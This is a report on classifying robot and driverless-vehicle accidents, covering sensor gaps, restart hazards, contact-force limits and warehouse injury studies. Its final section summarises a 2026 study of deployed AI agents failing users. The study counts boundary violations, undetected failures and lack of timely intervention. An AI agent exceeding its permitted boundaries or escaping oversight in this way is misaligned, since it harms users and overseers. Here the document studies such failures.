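Mistaking a waiting robot for one that is switched off is the hardest error to prove, because it depends on what the worker believed. *Mold Setter’s Head Struck By a Cycling Single-side Gantry Robot* describes a Michigan worker who died in January 2001. He had just changed a mould and apparently leaned into the machine to look for his tools, which put his head in the robot's path. He may have thought the robot was off, or not thought about it.

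Other workers know that a robot has power and enter its cell anyway. OHS Insider's *Robot Incident Results in $270,000 Fine for Parts Manufacturer* describes a maintenance worker who entered a cell through a light curtain without locking out the robot, because he thought the repair would be quick. The robot pressed against his back and seriously injured him. The court found that the company expected maintenance workers to use their own judgement about such repairs. A clearer status lamp might help someone who mistakes a waiting robot for one that is switched off, but it would do little for a worker who already knows the power is on. NIOSH's 1984 advice applies to both cases: "If the robot is stopped, don't assume that it will remain stopped."

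A repair that triggers the restart is dangerous even for a worker who understands the robot's current state, because the repair changes that state. It would help if the controller registered that the fault was gone but waited for a deliberate restart from outside the cell. As the 2024 death shows, the person who restarts the robot must also be able to tell that the cell is empty.

Zone boundaries cause trouble when people treat two areas as separate but the same controls can start equipment in both. SAFTENG's *A robot, a conveyor, two different maintenance crews, and an amputation* describes a July 2016 accident at a car plant, where a contractor replaced a motor on a robot and then restarted a conveyor from the master control panel. A technician inspecting the conveyor on the level above had just put a hand on the belt, and lost three fingers. The two crews had separate jobs on separate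 floors, but both jobs involved the conveyor that the panel controlled.

A machine handles a person as a workpiece when its sensor registers only that something is present. A sensor that measured height or weight would reject many people, but a foot or a hand might still be mistaken for a part. The grate at the meat-packing plant was a simpler solution because it kept people away from the platform altogether.

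### Freeing a trapped worker

In several of these accidents, people reached the victim but could not make the machine release them. After a colleague hit the emergency stop on Elsea's line, nobody there knew how to free her. The team leader fetched a technician from another part of the plant, who didn't know either. At the Michigan storage rack, colleagues could not move the robot with a teach pendant, so they unbolted the rack from the floor. Michigan State University describes another robot accident in which the pendants were on the far side of the cell and employees would have had to cross it to get them.

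An emergency stop can leave a robot arm pressing on the person it has pinned. Designers who consider only how to prevent contact may therefore fail to require that people nearby can release someone quickly.

This requirement probably mattered in 1984. The coroner saw no outward signs of crushing, and X-rays showed no injury to the operator's bones or organs. He died of brain damage after cardiac and respiratory arrest, so the continued pressure on his chest, rather than the first impact, probably killed him. A colleague heard the air hose hissing for 10 to 15 minutes before going to look, and the rescuers then had to fetch a second pendant from another robot because the first did not work. Sanderson and colleagues suggested programming robots to reverse when they meet an obstruction, and one American manufacturer had already developed such a system.

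## Investigated accidents with driverless vehicles and warehouse robots

A driverless vehicle has no fence around it, so people's safety depends on how much of the surrounding space its sensors cover and on what it does when that space seems clear.

### How a vehicle detects people and obstacles

The oldest sensor on automated guided vehicles (AGVs) is the contact bumper, a collapsible strip or plastic sheet fitted with a switch. Norcross, Bostelman and Falco (2015), in *Automated Guided Vehicle Bumper Test Method Development*, trace AGVs back to 1953 and note that many still carry bumpers. A vehicle that relies on a bumper has to stop before the bumper is fully compressed, so it can't travel fast. SICK, which makes laser scanners, says in *The perfect size of the protective field on an industrial autonomous vehicle* that the scanners allowed higher speeds because they detect people well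 before contact.

A typical scanner reads one horizontal plane near the floor. The vehicle slows down when an object is in the outer part of this plane, the warning field, and halts when one is in the inner part, the stop field. Doubling the speed roughly quadruples the braking distance, so the controller switches to longer fields as the vehicle speeds up. At low speed it uses shorter fields, which let the vehicle approach a shelf without stopping. *Implementation of Automated Guided Vehicles for the Automation of Selected Processes* describes a factory vehicle whose scanner has four configurable zones. The vehicle stops when something blocks its path and waits until the obstacle is gone.

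The American standard for these vehicles, B56.5, uses simple objects in place of people. An upright cylinder 70 millimetres in diameter and 400 millimetres tall represents a leg. Another cylinder, 200 millimetres in diameter and 600 millimetres long, lies in the vehicle's path and probably represents a torso or thigh. Bostelman, Hong and Eastman report that the standards committee considered adding a human-shaped test piece.

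At the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal laboratory, Norcross and colleagues drove bumpers against both cylinders. A polycarbonate bumper worked well head-on, with forces far below the limits in the standards. But when it struck at an angle of more than about 30 degrees, its front switch didn't detect the collision. In side impacts within 100 millimetres of the vehicle's body, the switch didn't trip before the test rig reached its load limit. If a turning vehicle hit someone from the side, the bumper might therefore never send a stop signal. If the supplier had specified the switch only for frontal contact, that would be a specification gap. Norcross and colleagues suggest that standards should include bumper tests at different angles.

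The force limits may also contain a gap. The European standard then in use allowed a bumper to press on the leg cylinder with up to 250 newtons, and the American standard allowed 134. German injury criteria set the limit for clamping a lower leg at 140 newtons. Many experts consider the German criteria too cautious, but neither vehicle standard explained where its figures came from.

### Where a working scanner detects nothing

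Bostelman, Shackleford and colleagues (2012), in *Safe Control of Manufacturing Vehicles Research Towards Standard Test Methods*, mounted a standard safety scanner on an automated guided vehicle at NIST to scan a plane 10 centimetres above the floor. A scanner in this position can't detect a hand flat on the floor, or a person who leans into the vehicle's path from the side with both feet outside it. Even a typical set of four scanners, some mounted vertically, leaves large regions in front of the vehicle uncovered.

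The NIST team tested obstacle detection with a black plate held above the floor, a ladder whose upper part leaned into the vehicle's path, and a mock forklift tine that moved into the path. The floor-level scanner could not detect these objects. A vertical scanner detected all three, and the vehicle stopped before touching them, but the plate had to be directly in line with the sensor. Three-dimensional cameras and laser sensors also detected the plate and the tine, but these devices were not approved for safety use, and the team had not connected them to the brakes.

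The 2012 edition of B56.5 already called for detection across the vehicle's whole outline, including its load. If a vehicle with only a floor-level scanner hit somebody who was leaning into its path, the cause would be a specification gap rather than a sensing failure, because the scanner would have worked as rated. The standard would provide the evidence that the coding rule requires.

Scanner errors can also stop a vehicle when there is no danger. When the NIST vehicle approached a shiny metal plate, spikes in the data made the plate seem much closer than it was, and the vehicle repeatedly stopped and restarted. Stopping too early is safe in itself, but frequent needless stops often bring somebody over to get the vehicle moving again.

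### The forklift death in Washington State

A worker at a water bottling plant died after dealing with a stop of this kind. The fullest account is *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (2018), by the Washington State FACE Program, a state partner in NIOSH's fatality investigations. The programme describes its findings as preliminary.

The plant moved pallets of bottles with driverless forklifts, which navigated using lasers and reflectors mounted around the warehouse. When a safety sensor detected an obstacle, the forklift stopped and sounded an alarm until somebody removed the obstacle. Long strips of plastic wrap often tore off the pallets and caught on the forks. Employees said that strips frequently hung down into the sensor's field and that the sensor detected them as obstacles.

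According to the manufacturer's manual, workers were supposed to trigger an emergency stop before removing an obstacle. The forklift would then stay still until somebody reset it by hand. Without an emergency stop, it resumed its task as soon as the obstacle was gone.

On December 9, 2015, an alarm sounded on one of the forklifts. A 45-year-old dock coordinator, who had worked at the plant for about a year, apparently went to remove a strip of plastic from under the raised forks. Investigators believe he was bending or kneeling outside the sensor's field and had not triggered an emergency stop. When he pulled the plastic away, the forks came down and crushed him against the wheel cover.

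Another worker heard noises over the radio, looked into the warehouse and saw him slumped over the forklift. When the forklift started moving again, the second worker ran over and triggered the emergency stop. The victim had severe injuries to his chest and jaw and died in hospital.

The sensor appears to have worked as designed. It correctly detected the plastic and then its absence. Its field covered the forklift's path, but the dangerous movement was the forks lowering with the worker underneath. The forklift also started again with the injured man lying across it, which suggests that he was outside the field.

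The case qualifies as a specification gap. The forklift resumed all its movements once its path was clear, including one that could crush somebody beside the path. The frequent alarms are evidence independent of the injury, because they show that removing plastic was a regular task. The manual had described the danger, so the code also gets the note "accepted limit".

The worker may have believed the forklift would stay still until someone reset it, or he may have known it would restart and expected to get clear in time. A sticker on the forklift prohibited working under raised forks, but that doesn't show whether he knew it would restart. The accident is therefore coded "cannot be determined" for mistaken expectation.

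State rules require employers to keep workers out from under the raised part of any industrial truck. The investigators recommended that employers copy the manufacturer's safety requirements into their own written procedures, train workers in the specific hazards, and use refresher courses and spot checks to verify compliance. According to the Washington State FACE Program, the company trained its staff to trigger an emergency stop first and introduced a long-handled snipping tool so that nobody had to reach under the forks.

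The tool is probably the more reliable measure, because it keeps people away from the forks even if they forget the emergency stop. Neither measure changes how the forklift restarts. A designer could have let the forklift resume driving automatically but required a manual reset before it lowered its forks. ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023) has a clause headed "Avoidance of automatic restart", but the standard's first European edition came out in 2020, five years after the accident.

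Schoonover and colleagues describe another injury documented by the Washington programme, involving a remote-controlled demolition robot. While moving the power cable, the operator bumped the control he wore at his waist against the machine, which moved and pinned him against a wall. The machine seems to have followed the signal it received, so this was not a sensing failure. A requirement that the control ignore accidental bumps might have prevented the injury, but we would need evidence from a risk assessment or earlier incidents to call its absence a specification gap.

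### People who step into the path too late

In 2012, colleagues at a Kraft Foods warehouse in Granite City, Illinois, found a worker pinned between a laser-guided automated guided vehicle (AGV) and a metal rack. MH&L's *Death by AGV is a Tragic Surprise*, a trade magazine column, reports that the victim's job was to oversee the AGVs. According to MH&L's *Fate's Often our Cruelest Teacher* (2012), an OSHA spokesman told the magazine that the agency had not had this type of event before, but he found three earlier citations over such vehicles, two of them at one site in New York. Both columns appeared while the investigation was still open and give no cause, so all three codes for this accident are "cannot be determined".

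*AGVs and Forklifts Gaining Sight for Safety* (Bostelman, 2013) mentioned recent reports of accidents in which the onboard sensors of automated guided vehicles (AGVs) had not detected nearby workers. The summary doesn't identify the accidents, and NIST's project developed test methods rather than investigating individual cases. The sensors could have missed a worker because the scanner was faulty, the worker was outside its scanning plane, or the worker stepped into the vehicle's path too late.

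Bostelman and colleagues designed their main experiment around the last of these possibilities, to find out what an AGV does when an obstacle appears inside the stop zone, too close for the vehicle to stop in time. In their first attempt, a winch pulled test pieces across the vehicle's path on a sled. The positions the vehicle recorded were off by half a metre on average, so the researchers couldn't be sure that a test piece had been inside the zone when the scanner detected it.

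For the second attempt, the researchers taped a printed grid to the floor and filmed it from above. When the approaching AGV crossed a light beam, a researcher pushed the leg cylinder into its path about 1 metre ahead. The stop zone was 2 metres long. They compared an emergency stop, after which this AGV coasted, with controlled braking, in which the computer slowed it down.

At 1 metre per second, the average deceleration distance was 0.72 metres when the vehicle coasted and 0.23 metres under controlled braking, a reduction of 68%. At the highest speed, which the paper gives as 1.2 metres per second in some places and 2 in others, the reduction was only 22%. In the faster runs, the vehicle kept its speed for a while before slowing. The researchers suspected a mechanical delay, or software that calculated there was still enough room, but did not establish the cause. These figures come from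 one vehicle and a small number of runs, so they don't show how industrial AGVs behave in general.

Early braking makes a collision less severe even when it can't prevent one. With constant braking, a vehicle loses the same amount of kinetic energy over every metre. If it needs 2 metres to stop and a person appears 1 metre ahead, it will hit them with half its original energy, at about 71% of its original speed. Any delay before the brakes engage raises the impact speed.

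### What B56.5 requires

The 2012 edition of B56.5 stated that the brakes could not be expected to work as designed if an object suddenly appeared within the stopping distance, for example if something fell from overhead or a pedestrian stepped out at the last instant. This wording did not require the vehicle to slow down at all.

NIST used its results to argue for a change. According to ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Grid-Video Obstacle Measurement* (2017), which turned the experiment into a standard test, the committee agreed that the vehicle must start braking, but added that it "may not be expected to stop in time to prevent contact with object". Weekly Safety's *Industrial Workplace Safety for Automated Guided Vehicles* quotes this wording from the 2019 edition. ANSI does not list the clause among the changes in the 2024 edition, so it is probably still in force. The 2024 edition took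 effect on December 16, 2025, according to CasterHQ's *ANSI/ITSDF B56.5-2024 AGV Safety Standard Is in Effect*.

NIST had asked for manufacturers to show that a vehicle in this situation reduced its energy to a safe level, which the committee would set. The adopted clause sets no level, so a heavy vehicle that starts braking but still strikes a pedestrian at nearly full speed could comply. ASTM's test can measure how much a vehicle slows, but it is optional.

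### Is a published limit still a specification gap?

If a vehicle brakes as required and still hits a pedestrian who stepped out late, the accident is coded as a specification gap with the note "accepted limit". One could object that the word "gap" is unfair, because no vehicle can stop instantly. The committee made the limit public, so employers can act on it with floor markings, mirrors at blind corners and training. B56.5 also restricts speed where there is little room beside the route. Weekly Safety gives the limits as 1.2 metres per second in "hazard zones" with too little clearance, and 0.3 metres per second in restricted areas where people can't escape or the sensors can't protect them.

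But the pedestrian may never have read the standard and has no control over the vehicle's speed. With the normal clearance of half a metre, a person who walks out from behind a rack at 1.6 metres per second reaches the vehicle's path in about 0.3 seconds. A vehicle travelling at 1.2 metres per second covers nearly 40 centimetres in that time. Both are behaving normally, but neither has much time to react.

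Forklifts with human drivers raise a similar problem. Bostelman and colleagues note that the American visibility standard allows up to 20% of the area around a forklift to be hidden from the driver, yet drivers are typically blamed when they hit someone. In both cases the standard allows a blind spot, and the person least able to remove it may be held responsible.

No AGV can stop instantly, but the employer and the supplier choose its speed, its route and where the racks stand. If an AGV passes a busy doorway at full speed, the plant could have slowed it down there, and a collision would be an ordinary specification gap as long as a risk assessment or earlier near misses had shown that the doorway was dangerous. The note "accepted limit" fits better where the plant had already taken such measures and a small risk remained.

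The Washington death shows another weakness of written limits. The manual's warning was correct, but it depended on a worker remembering an extra step each time a common alarm went off. Investigators advised copying the manufacturer's requirements into company procedures, which suggests that the plant's own rules were missing the warning. When designers publish a limit, someone else has to follow it, and they should count it as a safeguard only if they have good reason to think that person will.

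### Warehouse fleets

Large robot fleets often work in areas that people rarely enter, so an accident may start between two robots, or between a robot and the goods. The British online grocer Ocado runs warehouses in which robots drive on a grid and lift crates out of the stacks below. In February 2019, a fire destroyed its warehouse in Andover. Ocado attributed the fire to an electrical fault in a battery charging unit. In July 2021, three robots collided on the grid at its warehouse in Erith, and the collision started another fire.

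The two fires need different codes. The electrical fault at Andover was an "other fault", and the robots' picture of their surroundings doesn't seem to have mattered. The collision at Erith could have come from an error in a robot's position data (a sensing failure), a traffic rule that didn't cover the situation (a specification gap), or a mechanical failure (an "other fault"). A rule that separates moving robots may not prevent a collision when one breaks down in another's path, but there is no evidence that this happened at Erith.

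In December 2018, a can of bear repellent burst at an Amazon warehouse in Robbinsville, New Jersey, and 24 workers went to hospital. Early reports said that an automated machine had punctured the can. If so, the machine may have handled or driven over an object that no rule covered. A scanner that sweeps 10 centimetres above the floor would miss a small can lying on its side. This explanation is a guess, because the early reports didn't establish where the can was or what sensors the machine had.

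| Case | Sensing failure | Specification gap | Mistaken expectation | Fact that would decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kraft warehouse, 2012 | Cannot be determined | Cannot be determined | Cannot be determined | The worker's position and the state of the sensors |
| Washington forklift, 2015 | No | Yes, accepted limit | Cannot be determined | What the worker knew about the restart |
| Demolition robot and wall | No | Cannot be determined | Cannot be determined | Whether anyone had assessed accidental commands |
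| Amazon repellent, 2018 | Cannot be determined | Cannot be determined | Cannot be determined | How the can met the machine |
| Ocado Andover, 2019 | No; other fault | Cannot be determined | Cannot be determined | Whether the design allowed for a charger fire |
| Ocado Erith, 2021 | Cannot be determined | Cannot be determined | Cannot be determined | The robots' recorded positions and commands |

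Some of the missing evidence may exist in the vehicles' records. ASTM notes that manufacturers may have internal logs that show whether a vehicle started braking, but the companies that use the vehicles may not have access to them. An investigator with such a log could tell whether a pedestrian stepped out too late for the vehicle to stop or the scanner missed the pedestrian.

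## Tests and workplace studies of people beside collaborative and warehouse robots

Researchers have tested how hard a robot can press on a person before it hurts and how well people predict what a robot will do next. Economists have compared injuries in warehouses with and without robots. Most of this work tests assumptions that designers make about people.

### Keeping a distance or limiting contact

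The two main ways to let people share space with a running robot are speed and separation monitoring, which stops the robot before contact, and power and force limiting, which allows only gentle contact. *Safe physical HRI*, which combined the two methods in one mock application, notes that monitoring needs reliable estimates of the distance between the robot and parts of the body, while force limiting restricts the energy a person absorbs in a collision. A monitored robot can therefore hurt someone its sensors miss. A force-limited arm doesn't have to detect anyone in advance, but its designers must assume which part of the body it will hit and with what kind of surface.

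### How much force is too much?

ISO first published limits for contact between robots and people in 2016, in the technical specification ISO/TS 15066. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) explains that the limits are derived from pain thresholds and that the specification lists a maximum force and pressure for each region of the body. To find a threshold, researchers press a device against one spot on a volunteer's body and record the force and pressure at which pain begins. The force limit for hands and fingers is 140 newtons, roughly the weight of 14 kilograms. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) gives the same figure for the chest.

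An integrator also needs to know how fast the arm may move. ISO/TS 15066 treats the body part as a spring and assumes that it absorbs all the energy of the collision. With F for the force limit, k for the stiffness of the spring and μ for the combined effect of the two masses, the highest permitted speed is:

v = F / √(μk), where 1/μ = 1/(mass of body part) + 1/(mass of robot)

Suppose the moving part of the robot arm has an effective mass of 10 kilograms. A hand has an effective mass of 0.6 kilograms and a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre, which gives a maximum arm speed of 0.68 metres per second. The chest is softer, at 25 newtons per millimetre, but its effective mass is 40 kilograms, so it doesn't move out of the way as a hand does, and the maximum speed is only 0.31 metres per second. An arm that is slow enough for hands may therefore be too fast for someone who bends down and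 puts their chest in its path.

ISO/TS 15066 requires that contact not go beyond the onset of pain. But according to *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, researchers usually take the third quartile of the measured pain thresholds as the representative value, so about three quarters of the people tested felt pain at or below that force. In the paper's own tests, pain began below the ISO limits and became unbearable only above them. Very few of the participants who went up to the most pain they could bear had even minor bruises, so the limits seem to protect people from injury better than from pain.

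Most measurements also concern pinching, although a moving arm may strike someone and bounce off. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* reports that people tolerate about twice as much force in an impact as in pinching. This difference matters because ISO/TS 15066 defines pinching, or "quasi-static contact", in two ways. One definition requires only that the body part can't move away, and the other also requires prolonged pressure. *ISO/TS 15066* (2022), a paper named after the document it examines, describes a robot that briefly squeezes someone and then retracts. That is quasi-static contact under the first definition but an impact under the second, so two careful integrators could disagree about whether the same robot cell complies. If the robot squeezed a finger with 200 newtons, for example, it would exceed the 140-newton limit for quasi-static contact but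 stay within the impact limit, which is twice as high.

### A gentle arm with a sharp tool

Pressure depends on the area of contact as well as the force. If an arm pushes a flat pad of 10 square centimetres against a hand with a force of 140 newtons, the pressure is 14 newtons per square centimetre. If the arm holds a screwdriver with a tip of 5 by 1 millimetres, the same force produces 2,800 newtons per square centimetre, 200 times as much, but the arm's force sensors would give the same reading.

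Reducing the speed helps only up to a point. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a review of these safety limits, notes that the permitted speed falls in proportion to the contact area, so a robot with a very small contact area could hardly move. According to *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, ISO/TS 15066 does not allow sharp shapes on the surface of a cobot. The study's own load tests used only blunt and semi-sharp shapes. An integrator with a sharp tool therefore has to cover it, retract it when somebody is near, or keep people at a distance.

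Suppose an integrator relies on the arm's force rating and overlooks the screwdriver, and the arm stabs a worker's hand with a force below 140 newtons. The arm met its specification, so there was no sensing failure. The accident was a specification gap, because the force limit protects people only if the surface that touches them is blunt. The ban on sharp shapes is evidence of this gap that doesn't depend on the injury. If the worker trusted the arm to stop on contact, their expectation was correct.

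### From collaborative robots to collaborative applications

The 2025 revision of ISO 10218 deals with this problem by changing what counts as collaborative. The 2011 edition covered the robot and its tool, and readers had to infer that the assessment also included the parts, the intended use and the safeguards. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, by someone who worked on the revision, says the new edition covers them explicitly. According to IDEC, which sells industrial controls, an application now includes the robot with its tool, the workpieces, the task program, and any machinery that supports the task. Only the application as a whole can count as collaborative, so any robot can be part of a collaborative application if it has the right external equipment, as ELE Times' *The Revised Industrial Robot Safety Standard* notes.

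This change repairs a specification in Jackson's sense. A buyer who thinks of the arm as collaborative may conclude that it can't hurt anyone because it limits its force. That follows only if the tool, the workpiece and the surroundings are harmless too, and perhaps nobody has checked them. The new definition makes them part of the machine that the integrator has to assess. If an employer later replaces a suction cup with a blade, the earlier approval no longer applies, because the application has changed even though the arm is the same.

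According to IDEC, the revision also has a new clause on assessing contact between people and the moving parts of the application. The part for manufacturers now requires more than 20 safety functions, while the 2011 edition required only a few. According to ANSI, that part also divides robots into two classes and specifies a test for the maximum force of Class I robots. Both parts include material from ISO/TS 15066.

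It is too early to say whether these changes prevent injuries, because the registers of deaths, injuries and claims described earlier all end before 2023. *A comprehensive review and bibliometric analysis on collaborative robotics for industry* (Haghighi, Cheraghi and colleagues, 2025) cites the new standard but keeps the old usage, defining cobots as robots "inherently designed" to interact with people or share their space. Researchers who follow this usage will have the same trouble as users of the Ohio claims, where "collaborative" described the worker's involvement, not the robot's design.

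ISO states that Part 2 covers hazards in intended use and in specified kinds of misuse that the integrator can reasonably foresee. It doesn't cover hazards from the movement of a robot mounted on a driverless truck or another mobile platform, or hazards that arise when the public has access. An integrator who puts an arm on a vehicle has to combine several standards, and could miss a hazard that arises only when the arm and vehicle operate together, such as the arm reaching out while the vehicle turns.

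Protective stops work for an arm bolted to the floor because the arm is usually harmless once it stands still, but a humanoid robot, which walks on two legs, may fall over if it stops abruptly. Wen (2026), in *Toward Machine Risk Perception*, sorted 126 events involving humanoids and people into twelve types of accident. The most common, with 18 cases, was a robot falling onto a person.

Wen took these events from 48 research papers, 15 reports of industrial demonstrations and 63 online videos, apparently one event from each, rather than from accident records. The percentages therefore reflect what researchers write about and what people film. Only six events are stop or restart mishaps, but this doesn't mean that restarts are a minor hazard for humanoids, because demonstration videos rarely show anyone repairing a robot. The collection is more useful as a list of hazards for designers to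 consider than as evidence of how often they occur.

### Can people tell what a robot will do?

*Human Motor Reactions to Dangerous Motions in Robot Operations* (Helander and Karwan, 1987) describes an experiment by the Japanese researcher Nagamachi that resembles the situation in which many maintenance workers have been hurt. A robot dropped a part beneath its arm and then paused for up to 4 seconds. Participants judged how dangerous it would be to pick up the part during the pause. They considered pauses of 3 and 4 seconds completely safe, however fast the arm moved. Nagamachi thought even these pauses would be unsafe in a real plant and that the robot should have been switched off.

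Helander and Karwan doubt that this shows how workers would behave. The participants were students in a university laboratory, and the setting may have encouraged them to call the longer pauses safe. But later experiments also suggest that people judge whether a pause is safe by things that don't determine when the arm will move again. *Perception of safe robot idle time* (Or, Duffy and Cheung, 2009) tested 32 people in virtual reality and found that the robot's size and speed affected how long a pause seemed safe. The robot's program controls when it restarts, so a worker can't tell that from the arm's size.

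Another Japanese experiment measured how quickly people react when a robot does something they did not intend. Eleven participants pressed a button on a teach pendant to make the arm rise, but it moved towards them instead. They took 0.53 seconds on average to release the button. To allow for slow reactions, the researchers used a reaction time of 1.42 seconds. An arm moving at 14 centimetres a second travels about 20 centimetres in that time.

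At 25 centimetres a second, the limit that still applies in manual mode, the arm would travel about 36 centimetres in the same time. Helander and Karwan call that limit "clearly arbitrary" and write that members of the committees responsible for it recognised this. Programmers often work closer to the arm than 36 centimetres. The three-position switch makes it easier to stop the arm but can't shorten the time programmers need to notice that something is wrong.

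Designers can try to make a robot's intentions easier to see. In *Mirror Eyes* (2025), 33 people watched a robot and told it to stop when they saw it making a mistake. The robot had eyes on a screen, which sometimes also showed what it intended to do. For mistakes in the first step of a task, this extra display cut the average time before the stop command from 5.5 to 4.7 seconds. For mistakes in the second step, the average fell from 15.8 to 14.6 seconds, counted from the start of the task. These gains are smaller than the differences between participants, some of whom needed more than 9 seconds to stop a first-step mistake even with the display. A second can be enough to pull a hand away, but these participants were watching the robot and knew they had to stop it.

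In *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes* (2024), 20 participants watched a simulated robot sort objects into two bins and judged how reliable it was. They were poor at detecting changes in its accuracy. Even a worker who has relied on the same scanner for years might be slow to notice that it has started to miss people.

In *Perceived safety during human-robot interaction with an autonomous mobile robot*, NIOSH researchers Haney, Ammons and Choi measured surprise, which is related to prediction but easier to ask about. Fifty-six people loaded boxes onto a mobile robot in a virtual warehouse. Each completed 18 trials with different speeds, robot heights and routes, and rated their surprise from 1 to 6. When the robot moved at 1.5 metres per second, average surprise was 1.28 on a straight route and 1.72 on a route around the end of a shelf. At lower speeds,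 the route made no clear difference.

This supports slowing robots down at corners, but 1.72 is still near the bottom of the scale, and surprise declined as people got used to the task. In *Effects of robot arm design and movement speed during human-robot interaction*, the same researchers found that average surprise beside a virtual arm rose from 1.19 to 1.65 when the arm moved three times as fast. The two experiments probably used the same 56 people, since the participants' ages, sexes and work experience match exactly, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first. A virtual robot also can't hurt anyone, and *A Comparison of the Psychological Effects of Robot Motion* found that a robot's motion added much less to people's mental workload in virtual reality than beside a real machine.

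These experiments show that people can misjudge a robot even while paying attention to it, but not how often this causes injuries. None tested whether a technician about to clear a jam can tell if a motionless robot is switched off or waiting, although several of the investigated deaths may have begun when someone mistook a waiting robot for one that was switched off.

### Injuries in Amazon's warehouses

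A worker can also be hurt even when the robot moves as everyone expects and touches no one. In many Amazon warehouses, robots bring shelves to workers, who stand at fixed stations and pick out customers' orders. Using yearly injury records from 141 Amazon warehouses for 2016–2020, Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2025) found in *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* that warehouses with robots had 40% fewer severe injuries but 77% more non-severe ones.

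The reported finding is correct, but George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) explains that the researchers counted an injury as severe only if the worker missed work. A strained shoulder that led to weeks of light duty was counted as non-severe.

This probably explains much of an apparent contradiction. Engadget reports that the investigative outlet Reveal found a 50% higher rate of serious injuries at Amazon's robotic warehouses in 2016–2019. OnLabor, a blog on labour law, cites a union-backed report that found a 54% difference in 2019. A document from the Senate HELP Committee, which investigated Amazon's safety record, counts injuries that move a worker to modified duty as serious. If Reveal and the unions counted the same way, the study by Burtch and colleagues would class many of their serious injuries as non-severe.

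| Injury | Burtch and colleagues | Senate HELP Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Broken wrist, three weeks off work | Severe | Serious |
| Strained shoulder, three weeks of light duty | Non-severe | Serious |
| Small cut, back to the same job | Non-severe | Not serious |

The definition also allows a simpler explanation of the main result. Managers at robotic warehouses may find it easier to give injured workers light jobs instead of sending them home. The same strain would then count as severe in a traditional warehouse and non-severe in a robotic one. This could produce both percentages without any change in the number of injuries, but only if severe injuries made up about two thirds of the total in traditional warehouses. If their share was smaller, the total number of injuries must have risen.

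Amazon chose which warehouses would get robots rather than assigning them at random, so those warehouses may have differed from the rest in ways such as age, size or management. Burtch and colleagues therefore write that robots are "associated with" the changes.

The study's evidence about the pace of work is stronger because it combines several comparisons. It compared sprains and strains, which a faster pace should increase, with cuts, fractures and bruises. During busy periods such as Prime Day and Black Friday, when workers have to handle more orders, the gap between the two groups of injuries widened more in robotic warehouses than in traditional ones. This pattern would not appear if robotic warehouses were just more dangerous all year round or reported every injury more thoroughly. The comparison could still mislead if robotic warehouses hired more inexperienced workers for the busy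 periods, since new workers might be especially prone to strains.

The researchers also read thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. Those in robotic warehouses found the work less exhausting but more repetitive, and some said they had to pick two to three times as many items as workers elsewhere. People who post about their jobs may not be typical, but if output per worker did double, non-severe injuries per item would have fallen by about 11% even though each worker's risk rose by 77%. A company that measures safety by injuries per item could therefore report an improvement.

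### Should a safety specification cover pace?

Kowalski (2025), in *Unfulfilled*, surveyed more than 1,500 hourly workers in 16 warehouses of another American retailer. Workers beside robots, which choose the route and set the pace, reported less authority over decisions and lower job satisfaction than workers who pulled carts by hand. Workers at conveyors reported about the same levels as those beside robots, so the loss of control is not unique to robots. The survey covered attitudes and working conditions and can't show whether robots caused injuries.

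If a machine sets the pace of work, there is a good case for including pace in its specification. The designers assume that people can keep up the required rate for a whole shift without injury, just as the designers of a scanner assume a walking speed. Neither the contact limits nor the separation distance restricts how often someone has to reach for a shelf. Regulators already treat pace as a hazard. GeekWire reports that OSHA listed the fast pace of work among the causes of strain injuries at Amazon, along with long hours, heavy items and awkward movements.

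The main objection is that pace is a management decision. The integrator doesn't know the staffing, the breaks or next year's quota, and a rate that suits one worker may injure another. Employers also have remedies that no robot standard could provide. *Fighting for Safe Work* (2023), a brief from the workers' rights group National Employment Law Project, lists job rotation, fewer repetitions and adjustable workstations among them.

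Responsibility could be divided as it is for other hazards. The supplier would state the work rate it had assessed the station for, and the employer would have to reassess the station before exceeding that rate. The robots' software could enforce the limit by delivering shelves no faster. The limit might also prevent some accidents with moving machines, because a team behind on its quota, as Regina Elsea's was, has a reason to enter a cell without waiting for maintenance.

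The coding rule works badly for injuries related to work pace, because coders must identify the step that led to the harm, and a strain may develop over thousands of ordinary movements. A single sore shoulder will usually be coded "cannot be determined". Evidence from a whole warehouse can be enough to identify a specification gap if the software sets the rate, the robots follow it correctly, and strains become more common whenever the rate rises.

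## Incident records of software agents in shared workspaces

Software agents have no equivalent of the census of deaths or the compensation claims that cover robots. Researchers instead collect cases from news reports, security notices and posts by the people affected. Two such collections date from late 2026. In a few cases, the people or companies involved have published enough detail to attempt a classification.

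### Twelve failure modes in 695 incidents

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, searched the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, which together held 3,754 records in June 2026. They looked for known agent products, an "agentic" tag, and the words "agent" or "bot" in titles, then checked each hit against its news reports. They found 695 incidents in which a deployed agent failed someone using or encountering it. They also checked a random sample of 280 records that the search had not returned, and 23 qualified. At that rate, the search missed about 230 incidents, roughly a quarter of all qualifying incidents.

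Their definition of an agent includes companion chatbots, voice assistants and Tesla's Autopilot. They coded 453 incidents (65%) as low autonomy, meaning that the user took part in each step. Many of their examples in this group are chatbots, such as ones that invented newspaper articles or encouraged emotional dependence. They did not count chatbots separately, but chatbots clearly make up much of the corpus. The 242 high-autonomy incidents are closer to the software agents considered here, although they also include a fatal Autopilot crash.

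Two of the researchers read records of 200 incidents, described what went wrong in each and grouped the descriptions. After more than sixteen rounds of revision, they had 12 failure modes. An incident can have several. Both researchers then independently coded the same 139 incidents. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was between 0.74 and 0.93 for the failure modes and 0.95 for autonomy. The Korean studies of robot accidents reported no such check.

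Eight of the modes bear on agents that can change shared files or accounts:

| Failure mode | All incidents | Low autonomy (of 453) | High autonomy (of 242) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary violation | 261 | 170 (38%) | 91 (38%) |
| Failure goes undetected | 152 | 114 (25%) | 38 (16%) |
| Insufficient control | 81 | 45 (10%) | 36 (15%) |
| No timely intervention | 60 | 6 (1%) | 54 (22%) |
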